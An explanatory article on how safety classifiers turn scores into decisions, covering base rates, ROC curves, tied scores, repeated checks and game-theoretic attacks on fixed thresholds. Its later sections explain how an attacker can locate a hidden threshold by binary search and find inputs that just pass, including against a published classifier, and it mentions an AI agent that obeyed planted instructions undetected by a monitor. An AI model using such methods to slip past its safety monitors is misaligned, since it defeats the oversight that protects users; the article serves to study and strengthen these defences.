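# Sharp threshold effects in safety classifiers and how attackers exploit them

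## How a safety classifier's score becomes a decision

A safety classifier is a model that scores a system's inputs or outputs for harmfulness, so that the system can block them, send them to a reviewer or let them pass. Email providers run classifiers on incoming mail, social platforms on posts, and AI companies on chatbot requests and responses. Scores usually range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the message is more likely to be harmful. The system acts on messages that score at or above a threshold. Reducing the score to this decision discards most of its information. With a threshold of 0.5, the system treats a message at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99 but differently from one at 0.49.

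### One message, from score to action

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a current classifier from the AI company Reflection. It reads a user's request to an AI assistant, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm (fraud, chemical weapons, cyber offense and so on). By default, it flags the message if any score reaches 0.5. Suppose a request scores 0.46 for illegal activities, 0.12 for fraud and almost nothing elsewhere. It passes, but a near-identical request whose highest score is 0.51 gets flagged. A threshold of 0.4 would flag both. Teams can set their own threshold because the model supplies only the scores.

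The action that a flag triggers is a separate choice. Reflection built Iris to go through conversation logs, so its flags send conversations to a human reviewer. Other systems attach several actions to one score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) does this for phishing emails. It first converts an email's score into a rank, which is roughly the share of known legitimate emails that score at least as high. If that share is above 10%, the email goes through without review. Between 1% and 10% it goes to an analyst, and between 0.5% and 1% to a specialist. At 0.5% or less the system blocks the email automatically, though staff can reverse the block. Two emails with nearly the same rank are therefore treated differently if they fall on opposite sides of any of these three thresholds.

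AI companies also use a middle zone to save money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of Google's Gemini model and therefore costs almost nothing to run. The two-threshold version passes prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a second language model for a slower and more expensive judgment. Anthropic's design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has a cheap first classifier whose flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The first classifier can therefore flag a lot of traffic, and in one version it sent about 10% to the second stage.

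### Counting the errors

Take a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, and suppose that some threshold sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1 | 99 | 100 |

Recall, often called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 out of 91, or 99%.

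Each threshold gives a recall and a false-positive rate, which together are called its operating point. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, because every message that was already flagged stays flagged. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the system flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scores belong mostly to harmful messages, and then flattens.

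The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For safety work it can mislead badly, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. False-positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the graph's width and can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. Two classifiers can both have an AUROC of 0.98 while one catches 90% of harmful messages at a 1% false-positive rate and the other catches 10%. Ovalle and colleagues avoided this problem when deciding how much of their original model to keep by measuring the area only up to a false-positive rate of 10%.

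### Why harmless traffic dominates

The table above has as many harmful messages as harmless ones, and real traffic looks nothing like that. Put the same classifier, at the same threshold, in front of 1,000,000 messages of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 messages. A reviewer working through the pile would find one harmful message in about every 112. Precision has fallen from 99% to 0.9%, although recall and the false-positive rate have not moved at all. Writing π for the share of messages that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate:

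precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain indications of suicidal thoughts or intent. These are signs of distress rather than misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to any classifier that has to find them. Even at 0.05%, the example classifier would raise 450 true alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones.

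Computer security researchers described this problem long before it arose for chatbots. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. A detector that caught all 20 would still need a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate, not recall, limits such a system, and expected that a security officer who got mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them. The million-message example shows the same limit. Perfect recall would add ten true alarms, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive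 rate would have to drop to roughly 0.009%.

Operators who block messages automatically tend to work at a false-positive rate of 1% or below. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasoning's Razor* that deployed classifiers require a rate "often below 1%", and Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Log review can tolerate a higher rate, since a false alarm there takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't affect the user. Ovalle and colleagues compare models at a 5% limit. Small errors in the rate can still produce many extra false alarms. In an example from Bista and colleagues, a security team receives 50,000 emails a day and expects to review about 500 legitimate ones at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, it has to review about 750.

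Staying under such a limit can greatly reduce recall. Chegini and colleagues tested a language model they had trained to reason in writing before classifying content as safe or unsafe. At the default threshold of 0.5, it had an average recall of 76.9% over nine benchmarks and a false-positive rate of 15.3%. With the threshold high enough to keep the false-positive rate to 1%, recall was 13.8%.

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless messages are counted, so it is not very informative without a description of them. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), each monitor's threshold flagged exactly 1% of a pool of harmless WildChat messages. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of a second pool, built with the same filters from another public collection. Harmless messages on dangerous subjects are even harder to classify correctly. The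 classifiers in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had a low false-positive rate on one benchmark, but it did not stay low on legitimate requests about the same topics as the harmful ones.

### The textbook rule for the threshold

Accuracy is a poor guide to where the threshold should go. In the million-message example, a system that passes everything is right 99.99% of the time. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, set out the standard alternative, which is to put a cost on each kind of error and minimize the expected total. With a cost M for each harmful message missed and a cost A for each false alarm, the expected cost per message is

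π(1 − R)M + (1 − π)FA

Now lower the threshold a little. Recall rises by a small amount ΔR, which saves πM·ΔR. The false-positive rate rises by ΔF, which costs (1 − π)A·ΔF. The move pays for as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and the best threshold is the one where they balance:

ΔR/ΔF = (A/M) × (1 − π)/π

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. The operator should therefore pick the point where that slope equals the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss, multiplied by the number of harmless messages for each harmful one. (A curve with dents in it can have several such points. Provost and Fawcett deal with this by using the curve's outer boundary, its convex hull.)

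In their worked example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones five to one. If both errors are equally bad, the right slope is 5, on the steep left part of the curve where false positives are few. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false positive, the slope drops to 1/5 and the best point moves far to the right. With 100 harmful messages in a million, the slope for equally bad errors would be about 10,000, which in practice means flagging almost nothing. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the slope is about 10, and the operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point in the false positive rate adds at least ten percentage points of recall.

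The same reasoning works for a single message. If the score were a true probability p that the message is harmful, the system should flag it whenever pM is greater than (1 − p)A, where M is how bad a miss is and A is how bad a false alarm is. The threshold would be 0.5 if the two errors were equally bad, and about 0.001 if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The default of 0.5 therefore treats the errors as equally bad, which few if any operators are likely to believe. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to treat 0.5 as a starting point and choose their own threshold using a labeled sample of their own conversations.

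Nobody really knows the relative costs of a classifier's errors, such as how many wrongly refused chemistry students would equal one missed request for help with a weapon. Many operators instead fix a maximum false-positive rate and accept the best recall they can get within it, an approach that Provost and Fawcett call the Neyman-Pearson criterion. Kramár and colleagues partly state the costs by choosing a threshold that minimizes a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Because the weights apply to rates rather than counts, they have to reflect the rarity of attacks as well as the costs of errors.

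The best threshold depends on the goal, even for one classifier on one set of prompts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports a best threshold of 0.60 when scoring how well the filter picked out harmful prompts, and 0.74 when scoring the whole system's decisions to answer or refuse.

### Attackers who respond, and what they know

The cost-minimizing rule takes the ROC curve as given. That is reasonable for a disease, which doesn't adapt to the test, but a strategic attacker adapts an attack to what is known of the classifier. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný argue that the rule is optimal only when there are no such attackers. Their running example is password guessing. The attacker chooses how many passwords to try per second, and the defender chooses how many login attempts per second should trigger an inspection. If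 the defender's threshold is too high, the attacker has a good chance of getting in, and if it is too low, the defender has to investigate many people who forgot their passwords. Past data and the slope rule would yield a threshold in between, but an attacker who knows it will guess slightly more slowly. The recall that the defender read off the curve was measured on earlier attacks and doesn't describe this one. Lisý and colleagues keep the ordinary cost calculation for attackers who don't adapt, and treat the choice of threshold as a game against those who do.

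How far an attacker can adapt depends on what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists knowledge separately from goals and capabilities in its classification of attacks on AI. An outsider attacking a safety classifier might know the score, the threshold, or only whether the system flagged a given item.

Anyone can run a copy of Iris to find out what score a message would get, because Reflection has published the model's weights. The threshold a team uses may not be public. Without it, an outsider can tell which of two messages gets a worse score, but not whether either would pass. If the team never changed the default threshold, outsiders can know that too.

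Knowing the threshold is more useful to someone who also knows their score. Applicants for a state benefit know both, because the income limit is public and they know their own income. A chatbot company that announced a threshold of 0.5 but kept its classifier on its own servers would reveal much less, because users could not see their messages' scores.

Most users of a hosted chatbot can see only whether a request went through, and even that doesn't reliably show what the classifier decided. The chatbot may refuse a request that the classifier didn't flag, and a message quietly sent to a human reviewer looks to the user exactly like one that passed. Still, each outcome gives a little information about where the threshold is, and a patient attacker can collect many of them.

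This arrangement raises two questions. The first is why moving the threshold by a few hundredths, or a slight drift in the scores, can change recall by tens of points or multiply the false alarms when nothing else in the system changes. The second is what a strategic attacker gains from knowing the score, the threshold or only the decisions, and whether an operator can remove that gain by randomizing the threshold or by changing the classifier before the attacker can use the knowledge.

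## The mathematics of jumps in recall and false-positive rates

Moving the threshold slightly changes decisions only on messages that score close to it. How fast recall and the false-positive rate change therefore depends on how many messages score there.

Write f₁(s) for the density of harmful messages' scores, meaning the share of harmful messages per unit of score near s, and f₀(s) for the same thing among harmless messages. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) expresses the two rates at a threshold t as the areas under these densities above t:

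R(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ f₁(s) ds  and  F(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ f₀(s) ds

Now lower the threshold by a small amount δ. The newly flagged messages are the ones with scores between t − δ and t, so

ΔR ≈ f₁(t)·δ  and  ΔF ≈ f₀(t)·δ

If 3% of harmful messages score between 0.49 and 0.50, lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.49 adds three percentage points of recall, however good the classifier is overall. If many messages share exactly the same score, the density at that score is infinite. When the threshold crosses it, recall jumps by the fraction of harmful messages with that score, and the false-positive rate jumps by the fraction of benign messages with that score.

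Dividing the change in recall by the change in false-positive rate gives ΔR/ΔF = f₁(t)/f₀(t). The slope of the ROC curve at t is therefore how many times as common a score of t is among harmful messages as among harmless ones. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) also uses this result to find the threshold that minimizes loss.

Adding δ to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by δ, so a model update that shifts the scores can change both recall and the false-positive rate even if the threshold stays the same. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple bound for changes that differ from message to message. If, for any small ε, at most a fraction L·ε of harmless messages score within ε of the threshold, then score errors of up to ε can change at most that fraction of the decisions on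 harmless messages. If many harmless messages are tied exactly at the threshold, no finite L exists, and an arbitrarily small error can change the decisions on all of them.

### Tied scores

Suppose a classifier gives only round scores, and a test on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful messages comes out like this:

| Score | Harmless | Harmful | False-positive rate with the threshold here | Recall |
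|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 600 | 0.15% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 25 | 250 | 0.40% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 90 | 1.00% | 94% |
| Lower | 9,900 | 60 | | |

Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.80 changes nothing because no message scores in between, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers recall by 25 percentage points. An operator with a false-positive limit of 0.40% can use a threshold of 0.8 and catch 85% of harmful messages. If the limit is 0.39%, one fewer false alarm per 10,000 harmless messages, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.9 and catches 60%. The false-positive rate is then only 0.15%, but no other threshold would catch more harmful messages within the limit.

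With ties this large, the comparison sign in the code matters. Flagging only scores above 0.8, rather than scores of at least 0.8, lowers recall from 85% to 60%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of monitors that read the internal activations of AI agents, reports a similar mismatch between its stored rule, which flagged scores equal to the threshold, and its statistical guarantee, which assumed those scores were not flagged. No test score equaled a threshold, so correcting the rule changed no decisions.

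Ties are common when the classifier is a general language model that states a probability in words. The two models that Bista and colleagues prompted this way used only 10 or 11 different values. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows how such scoring loses information: a model can be confident about one answer and uncertain about another, and still give both the same score. Recalibration doesn't restore the difference because, as Bista and colleagues point out, any adjustment that keeps scores in order maps equal scores to equal scores.

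Flagging a random share of the tied messages fills the gaps. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) proves that this makes every false-positive rate attainable. In the example, the system could flag everything at 0.9 and a random 96% of the messages at 0.8. That gives 39 false alarms on average and a recall of 84%, so the tighter limit lowers recall by one point instead of 25. But the same message may pass one time and be flagged the next.

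### Finite test sets

The test also cannot distinguish 0.39% from 0.40%. At 95% confidence, 40 false alarms among 10,000 harmless messages fit any true rate from about 0.29% to 0.54%.

On a test set with n harmless messages, the measured false-positive rate is always a multiple of 1/n. With 1,000 messages, it moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so a threshold meant to give a rate of 0.1% depends on the scores of the one or two highest-scoring harmless messages. Recall measured on 50 harmful messages moves in steps of 2 percentage points. These steps appear even if the classifier gives every message a different score.

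A classifier can produce no false alarms in a test and still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent harmless messages is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on F, with 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to harmful outputs from AI models, but it also works for false alarms. With zero events in 520 trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.57%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with zero events.

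The same arithmetic sets a minimum size for the sample an operator uses to choose a threshold. To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, Gao needs at least 59 independent harmless cases, even with the threshold at the highest harmless score. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), which deals with AI that checks a safety step in surgery, uses a 90% confidence level, which requires 45 cases for a 5% limit and 230 for a 1% limit. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold there.

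A threshold can meet a false-positive limit on the test set and still exceed it on new messages. Suppose an operator picks a threshold that flags exactly 10 of 1,000 harmless messages and reports a false-positive rate of 1%. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives a formula for the chance that the true rate is higher, which here is about 58%. To bring that chance below 5%, the operator would need a threshold that flags only 4 of the 1,000.

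### The tail of the harmless scores

A stricter threshold can reduce recall a lot, even with unlimited data and no tied scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for harmless examples and mean 2 for harmful ones. The AUROC is then 0.92, and recall at a threshold t is Φ(2 − t), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *Ethics2vec* (2025) gives the general formula for any two means and standard deviations.

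| False-positive rate | Threshold | The threshold as a probability | Recall | Slope of the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 76% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.78 | 64% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.93 | 37% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.985 | 14% | 65 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.996 | 4% | 230 |

The middle column converts the threshold from a raw score to the probability that a message with that score is harmful, assuming harmful and harmless messages are equally common. Raising the threshold from 0.93 to 0.985 on this scale lowers recall by 23 percentage points. The raw scores of harmful messages are spread smoothly, but the conversion squeezes a large share of them into the last few hundredths below 1.

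The slope column gives the change in recall per point of change in the false-positive rate. Around a false-positive rate of 10%, lowering the rate by one percentage point lowers recall by about two points. Around 0.1%, lowering it by a hundredth of a point lowers recall by about two thirds of a point.

False alarms are sensitive to drift for a related reason. If all harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation, a false-positive rate of 10% roughly doubles, to 22%. A rate of 1% becomes 3.4%, and a rate of 0.1% becomes 0.48%, nearly five times as many false alarms. The factor grows as the threshold moves further out, because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks by a larger proportion with each equal step.

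Real classifiers can do worse than this model. On activations from Meta's Llama 3, one of Chen and colleagues' detectors had an AUROC of 0.937 but a recall of only 46% at a 5% false-positive rate. Two normal distributions with that AUROC and equal spreads would give about 70%. The comparison is rough because both measured figures are averages over three kinds of harmful material. We would expect a shortfall like this if a minority of harmless inputs scored unusually high, because the operator would have to raise the threshold above most of them.

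### Many weak signals

The calculations so far vary the threshold. Detection can also rise steeply as an attack gets stronger, even though the threshold stays fixed.

A classifier might look for 100 independent warning signs and flag a message when at least 30 are present. If ordinary messages show each sign with a probability of 20%, it flags about 1% of them. Stronger attacks show each sign more often, and the classifier flags 15% of attacks when that probability is 25%, 54% when it is 30%, and 98% when it is 40%. With 10,000 signs and a threshold of 3,000, nearly the whole rise takes place between 29% and 31%. With n signs, the number present varies from message to message in proportion to √n, so the share present varies in proportion to 1/√n, and 100 times as many signs make the rise ten times narrower.

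Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the same scaling for a monitor that checks for drops in a language model's accuracy. If accuracy starts at 80% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a monitor using 20 answers from one conversation has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 24 points. Pooling six conversations reduces the detectable drop to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. The same rule also limits people who hide messages in images. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a file four times as large can conceal only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection.

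Combining weak signals helps security systems detect more attacks, but it also produces more false alarms. In a simulation for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an intruder left three faint traces on one account or service. Fixed rules detected 25% of these cases, and the best method of combining evidence detected 88%, but with hundreds of false alarms a day. With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, one combining method still detected 37%, while the fixed rules detected none. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports a larger gain from a signal that was correct for only 16% of the users it marked. When the system counted the marked users around each driver and acted on drivers with unusually many, precision rose to about 94%.

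Probability theorists have studied rises of this kind extensively. The standard setting is n independent variables, each switched on with probability p, and an event that switching on more variables can never undo. For example, a random network becomes connected as links become more likely. *Threshold for monotone symmetric properties through a logarithmic Sobolev inequality* (2005) defines the threshold width as the range of p over which the event's probability rises from some small ε to 1 − ε. Russo and Margulis proved that the rate at which this probability rises with p equals the sum of the variables' influences. A variable's influence is the chance that it alone decides the outcome. This is the density rule again. In the example with 100 signs, one sign decides the outcome when exactly 29 of the other 99 are present, so the rise is steep where many messages are right at the threshold.

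Friedgut and Kalai showed that the width shrinks as n grows for every such event that treats its variables alike. General theorems of this type guarantee much less narrowing than simple counting provides. In *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010), Kalai and Mossel prove a bound on the width of order log log n / log n. Ignoring constants, that is 0.24 for 10,000 variables, compared with 0.01 for the 1/√n width of simple counting. A simple majority vote climbs faster at p = 1/2 than any other rule in this setting; the proof is an exercise in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011).

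The analogy with safety classifiers fails in several ways, most importantly because signals drawn from one message tend to be correlated, not independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 signals narrow the rise no more than 10 independent ones would, and adding more makes almost no difference. Signals may also carry unequal weight. If one feature alone decides the outcome, a case the lectures call a dictator, the probability of a flag is just p and the rise never narrows. The theorems also assume that all the signals are turned up or down together, but an attacker can concentrate on the few that matter most.

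*Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (2024) calls a threshold sharp only if its width becomes negligible compared with its location. Flagging at 30% of signs meets this definition, but an operator with 10,000 signs would probably not keep that rule, since flagging at 21% would already hold the false-positive rate to 1%. If signs are added under a fixed false-positive limit, the width and the distance from ordinary traffic to the detection point both shrink as 1/√n. With 100 signs, an attack with a 90% chance of detection is about four times as far above the ordinary level as one with a 10% chance. With 10,000 signs, it is still about three and a half times as far. Adding signs therefore exposes weaker attacks, but the rise in detection is hardly any steeper relative to that distance.

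### Many checks on one conversation

A false-positive rate per check can be very different from the rate per conversation. Suppose a system checks a harmless conversation 1,000 times, once for each new piece of text, and each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Gao gives a smaller case: a 5% rate per check becomes 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20.

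Checks on one conversation are rarely independent, because they often read much of the same text. This correlation concentrates false alarms in fewer conversations. If the 1,000 checks came in 50 runs of 20, and the checks within each run always agreed, the chance of a false alarm in the conversation would be 4.9%. Or suppose 99% of harmless conversations never set off the classifier, while the other 1%, perhaps about chemistry homework, set it off on a tenth of their checks. The average rate per check is still 0.1%, but only 1% of conversations get an alarm, and each of those gets about a hundred. Without knowing the correlation, an operator can say only that the rate per conversation lies between p and np, or between 0.1% and 100% in this example, no matter how much data they have on single checks.

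Many classifiers flag an entire input if any one part looks unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this rule to long inputs by splitting them into overlapping windows. This keeps attackers from hiding harmful text in a part the classifier never reads, but it also gives harmless inputs more chances to be flagged by mistake. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tried an extreme version on three language models, taking the highest score at any word fragment (token) in the prompt. This flagged every attack, but also every harmless prompt in a set written to sound dangerous. On the Llama model, those harmless prompts averaged 0.229 at the last token, while their highest scores averaged 0.998.

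Averaging neighboring scores before taking the maximum reduces the effect of a single spike. Cunningham and colleagues compared window lengths for their streaming classifier and got the best results from averaging over about 16 tokens, while much shorter or longer windows did worse. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) goes further and requires several separate segments to support a flag.

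The more general remedy is to set the threshold using whole conversations. *E-valuator* (2025) records the highest score in each harmless sequence and sets the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect any correlation in the data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) also calibrates on full sequences, and its single-threshold monitors kept false alarms within the chosen limits. The guarantee covers only the lengths in the calibration data, as *When accuracy hides risk* notes for its own monitor, so a threshold set on 20-turn conversations may not keep false alarms within the limit in 200-turn conversations.

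Limiting the false-positive rate per conversation can require a much higher threshold. To keep false alarms to 1% over 1,000 independent checks, each check needs a false-positive rate of about 0.001%. In the normal-distribution example, a single harmful passage would then have only a 1.2% chance of detection, down from 37% at a 1% false-positive rate per check. Repetition also helps the defender. If the harm continued through 100 independent checks, the chance of catching it at least once would be about 70%.

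Gao found a severe loss of this kind in an experiment with an AI agent that had read planted instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts, almost the same as in the normal-distribution example. Each case consisted of ten attempts. With the threshold set to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions.

### True jumps and artifacts

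Of these mechanisms, only tied scores make a rate jump in the strict sense, with no operating points in between. The tail of a normal distribution, the sum of many signals and the buildup over repeated checks all produce steep but continuous changes. A small test set also produces apparent jumps, but these come from the sample rather than the classifier. Evaluators can distinguish them from real jumps by testing on more data, because sampling steps shrink as 1/n, while a score shared by 25% of harmful messages is still shared by about 25% in a test a hundred times as large. Rounding creates real jumps if the system rounds scores before comparing them with the threshold, but only apparent ones if it rounds them just in its logs.

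How sharply recall and false-positive rates change with the threshold also depends partly on the scale used for scores. In the normal-distribution example, losing 23 points of recall requires moving the threshold by 0.76 on the original scale but only about 0.05 on the probability scale. The operating points and the trade-off between recall and false positives are the same on both scales. Tied scores stay tied under any change of scale that preserves the order of scores.

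Graphs can hide jumps in recall and false-positive rates. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) notes that people commonly join the available points with straight lines when the rates are discontinuous. In the tied-score example, such a line passes through a false-positive rate of 0.39% and a recall of 84%. An operator reading the graph would expect the tighter limit to lower recall by one point, but without random flagging it lowers recall by 25 points.

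A similar shortcut can put wrong numbers into a table. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, checked 21 published versions of a classifier that looks for malicious instructions copied from one email to another. When no message scored exactly at the chosen threshold, the software estimated the rates by linear interpolation between the nearest recorded thresholds. As a result, all 21 versions had at least one wrong rate. The worst error that Xiao describes was in a version that could give only two scores. Its published false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but Xiao counted the flagged messages directly and found 23 among 1,500 harmless ones, or 1.5%.

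## What theory says about attacking a fixed threshold

Recall on past attacks poorly predicts recall against strategic attackers, because they look for the most damaging input that still passes the classifier.

### The strongest attack that passes

In the password-guessing example, Lisý and colleagues assume that the attacker's reward for undetected guessing never falls as the guessing rate rises. An attacker who is caught receives a penalty, and one who doesn't attack gets nothing. If the attacker knows the threshold, every rate below it is equally safe, so the best choice is the highest rate below the threshold.

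Suppose a defender inspects any source that makes at least 10 login attempts per second, and 90 of the last 100 attacks ran at least that fast. Recall on past attacks is 90%. Attackers who know the limit make 9 guesses a second, and recall against them is zero. If the defender lowers the limit to 5, which would have caught, say, 97 of the past attacks, informed attackers slow down to 4 guesses a second and recall against them is still zero. The lower limit still helps, because it cuts an undetected attacker from about 778,000 guesses a day to 346,000. When attackers know a fixed threshold, its value depends on how much harm they can do while staying below it.

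Real traffic contains both strategic attackers and attackers who don't adapt. If there are A strategic attackers for every non-adaptive one, and recall on the non-adaptive ones is R, overall recall is R/(1 + A). With equal numbers of each, a recall of 90% falls to 45%. Lisý and colleagues find the best fixed threshold by minimizing the sum of the harm from the strongest undetected attack and the ordinary cost of errors. In the two intrusion detectors they examine most closely, this reduced the expected cost only slightly compared with ignoring strategic attackers, while randomizing the threshold reduced it more.

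An attacker can sometimes do better by exceeding the threshold. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) let attackers keep their reward even when the defender detects them, as when a malicious app earns money before the store removes it. If a full-strength attack is worth 10 and the strongest one that passes is worth 6, the attacker should ignore the threshold whenever the penalty for getting caught is less than 4. This model fits systems where a reviewer checks flags hours later better than systems that block messages immediately. A second detector can make a weaker attack the better choice. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that stronger attacks may also be easier to detect, so an attack just under one threshold may still be too conspicuous for another system.

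The speed-limit argument also holds only if the score tracks the harm. In the password game it tracks it almost perfectly, because the score is the guessing rate. A text classifier only estimates harm from wording, so an attacker may be able to lower the score without reducing the harm much.

### Finding a hidden threshold

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't help much if attackers can control their scores and see the decisions. Suppose the threshold is between 0 and 1. Each yes-or-no answer can rule out half of the remaining range, so finding the threshold to within e takes about log₂(1/e) trials. That is 7 trials for a precision of 0.01, 10 for 0.001 and 20 for one in a million. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that no method has a better worst case.

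These counts assume that the attacker can be flagged any number of times without consequence. Say a login system uses one of 1,000 possible limits. Finding out which one takes at most 10 trials if flags are unlimited, but up to 45 if the attacker can be flagged only twice, and up to 999 if only once. Closing an account at its first flag can therefore protect a hidden threshold far better than secrecy alone, unless new accounts are easy to get.

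### Classifiers with many features

Most senders can change their score only indirectly, by changing words, links or timing, because the classifier combines many such features into a score. Lowd and Meek (2005) formalized this problem in *Adversarial Learning*. The classifier flags the attacker's ideal attack, and every change makes the attack less useful to the attacker. Lowd and Meek asked how many yes-or-no answers the attacker needs from the classifier to find a version that passes with close to the smallest possible loss of usefulness.

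Their theorems cover linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous numbers and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, an attacker can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. If each feature is simply present or absent and all changes cost the same, the attacker can find a passing version with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker can do this while knowing rather little about the classifier. Even working out whether a given feature ever affects a decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

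Nelson and colleagues extended the result to classifiers whose flagged or passing region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. They also showed that attackers don't need to map the boundary between the two regions, a task that can take exponentially many queries.

These polynomial bounds differ enormously in size. With D features and L halving steps, the bound is on the order of L + √L·D queries when the flagged region is convex, and D⁵ (ignoring logarithms) when the passing region is convex. For 1,000 features and 10 steps, that is roughly 3,000 and 10¹⁵ queries, leaving out constants. A patient attacker could make 3,000 queries but not 10¹⁵, although D⁵ is only what their method guarantees and a better one may exist. Both bounds also assume that the attacker wants to minimize a weighted sum of changes to the ideal attack. If the attacker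 wants to minimize straight-line distance instead, getting close to the minimum can take exponentially many queries.

Both papers assume that the attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of them, which Lowd and Meek call an idealization. A chatbot user controls only the words, and many combinations of the numbers that a neural network computes from words probably match no sentence. The theorems also put no limit on queries. Nelson and colleagues concede that probing around the intended attack makes an attacker's aims easier to infer, and Miller and colleagues discuss detecting the probes as a defense.

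The classifier also has to stay the same during the search and give the same answer to the same input. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question, and asked whether what an attacker learns about a frequently retrained spam filter would still be useful the next day.

For safety classifiers, the altered attack's remaining usefulness to the attacker may matter most. The theorems show that an attacker can find a version that passes with close to the smallest possible change, but that version may not be worth sending. Spam that no longer names the product won't sell it, and a request for dangerous instructions may pass only once it is too vague to get a useful answer.

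Modern classifiers are generally neither linear nor convex, so the theorems don't establish whether they are safe from such searches or vulnerable to them. With a published model such as Iris, an attacker only has to find the threshold, which is again a one-dimensional search that takes a handful of trials.

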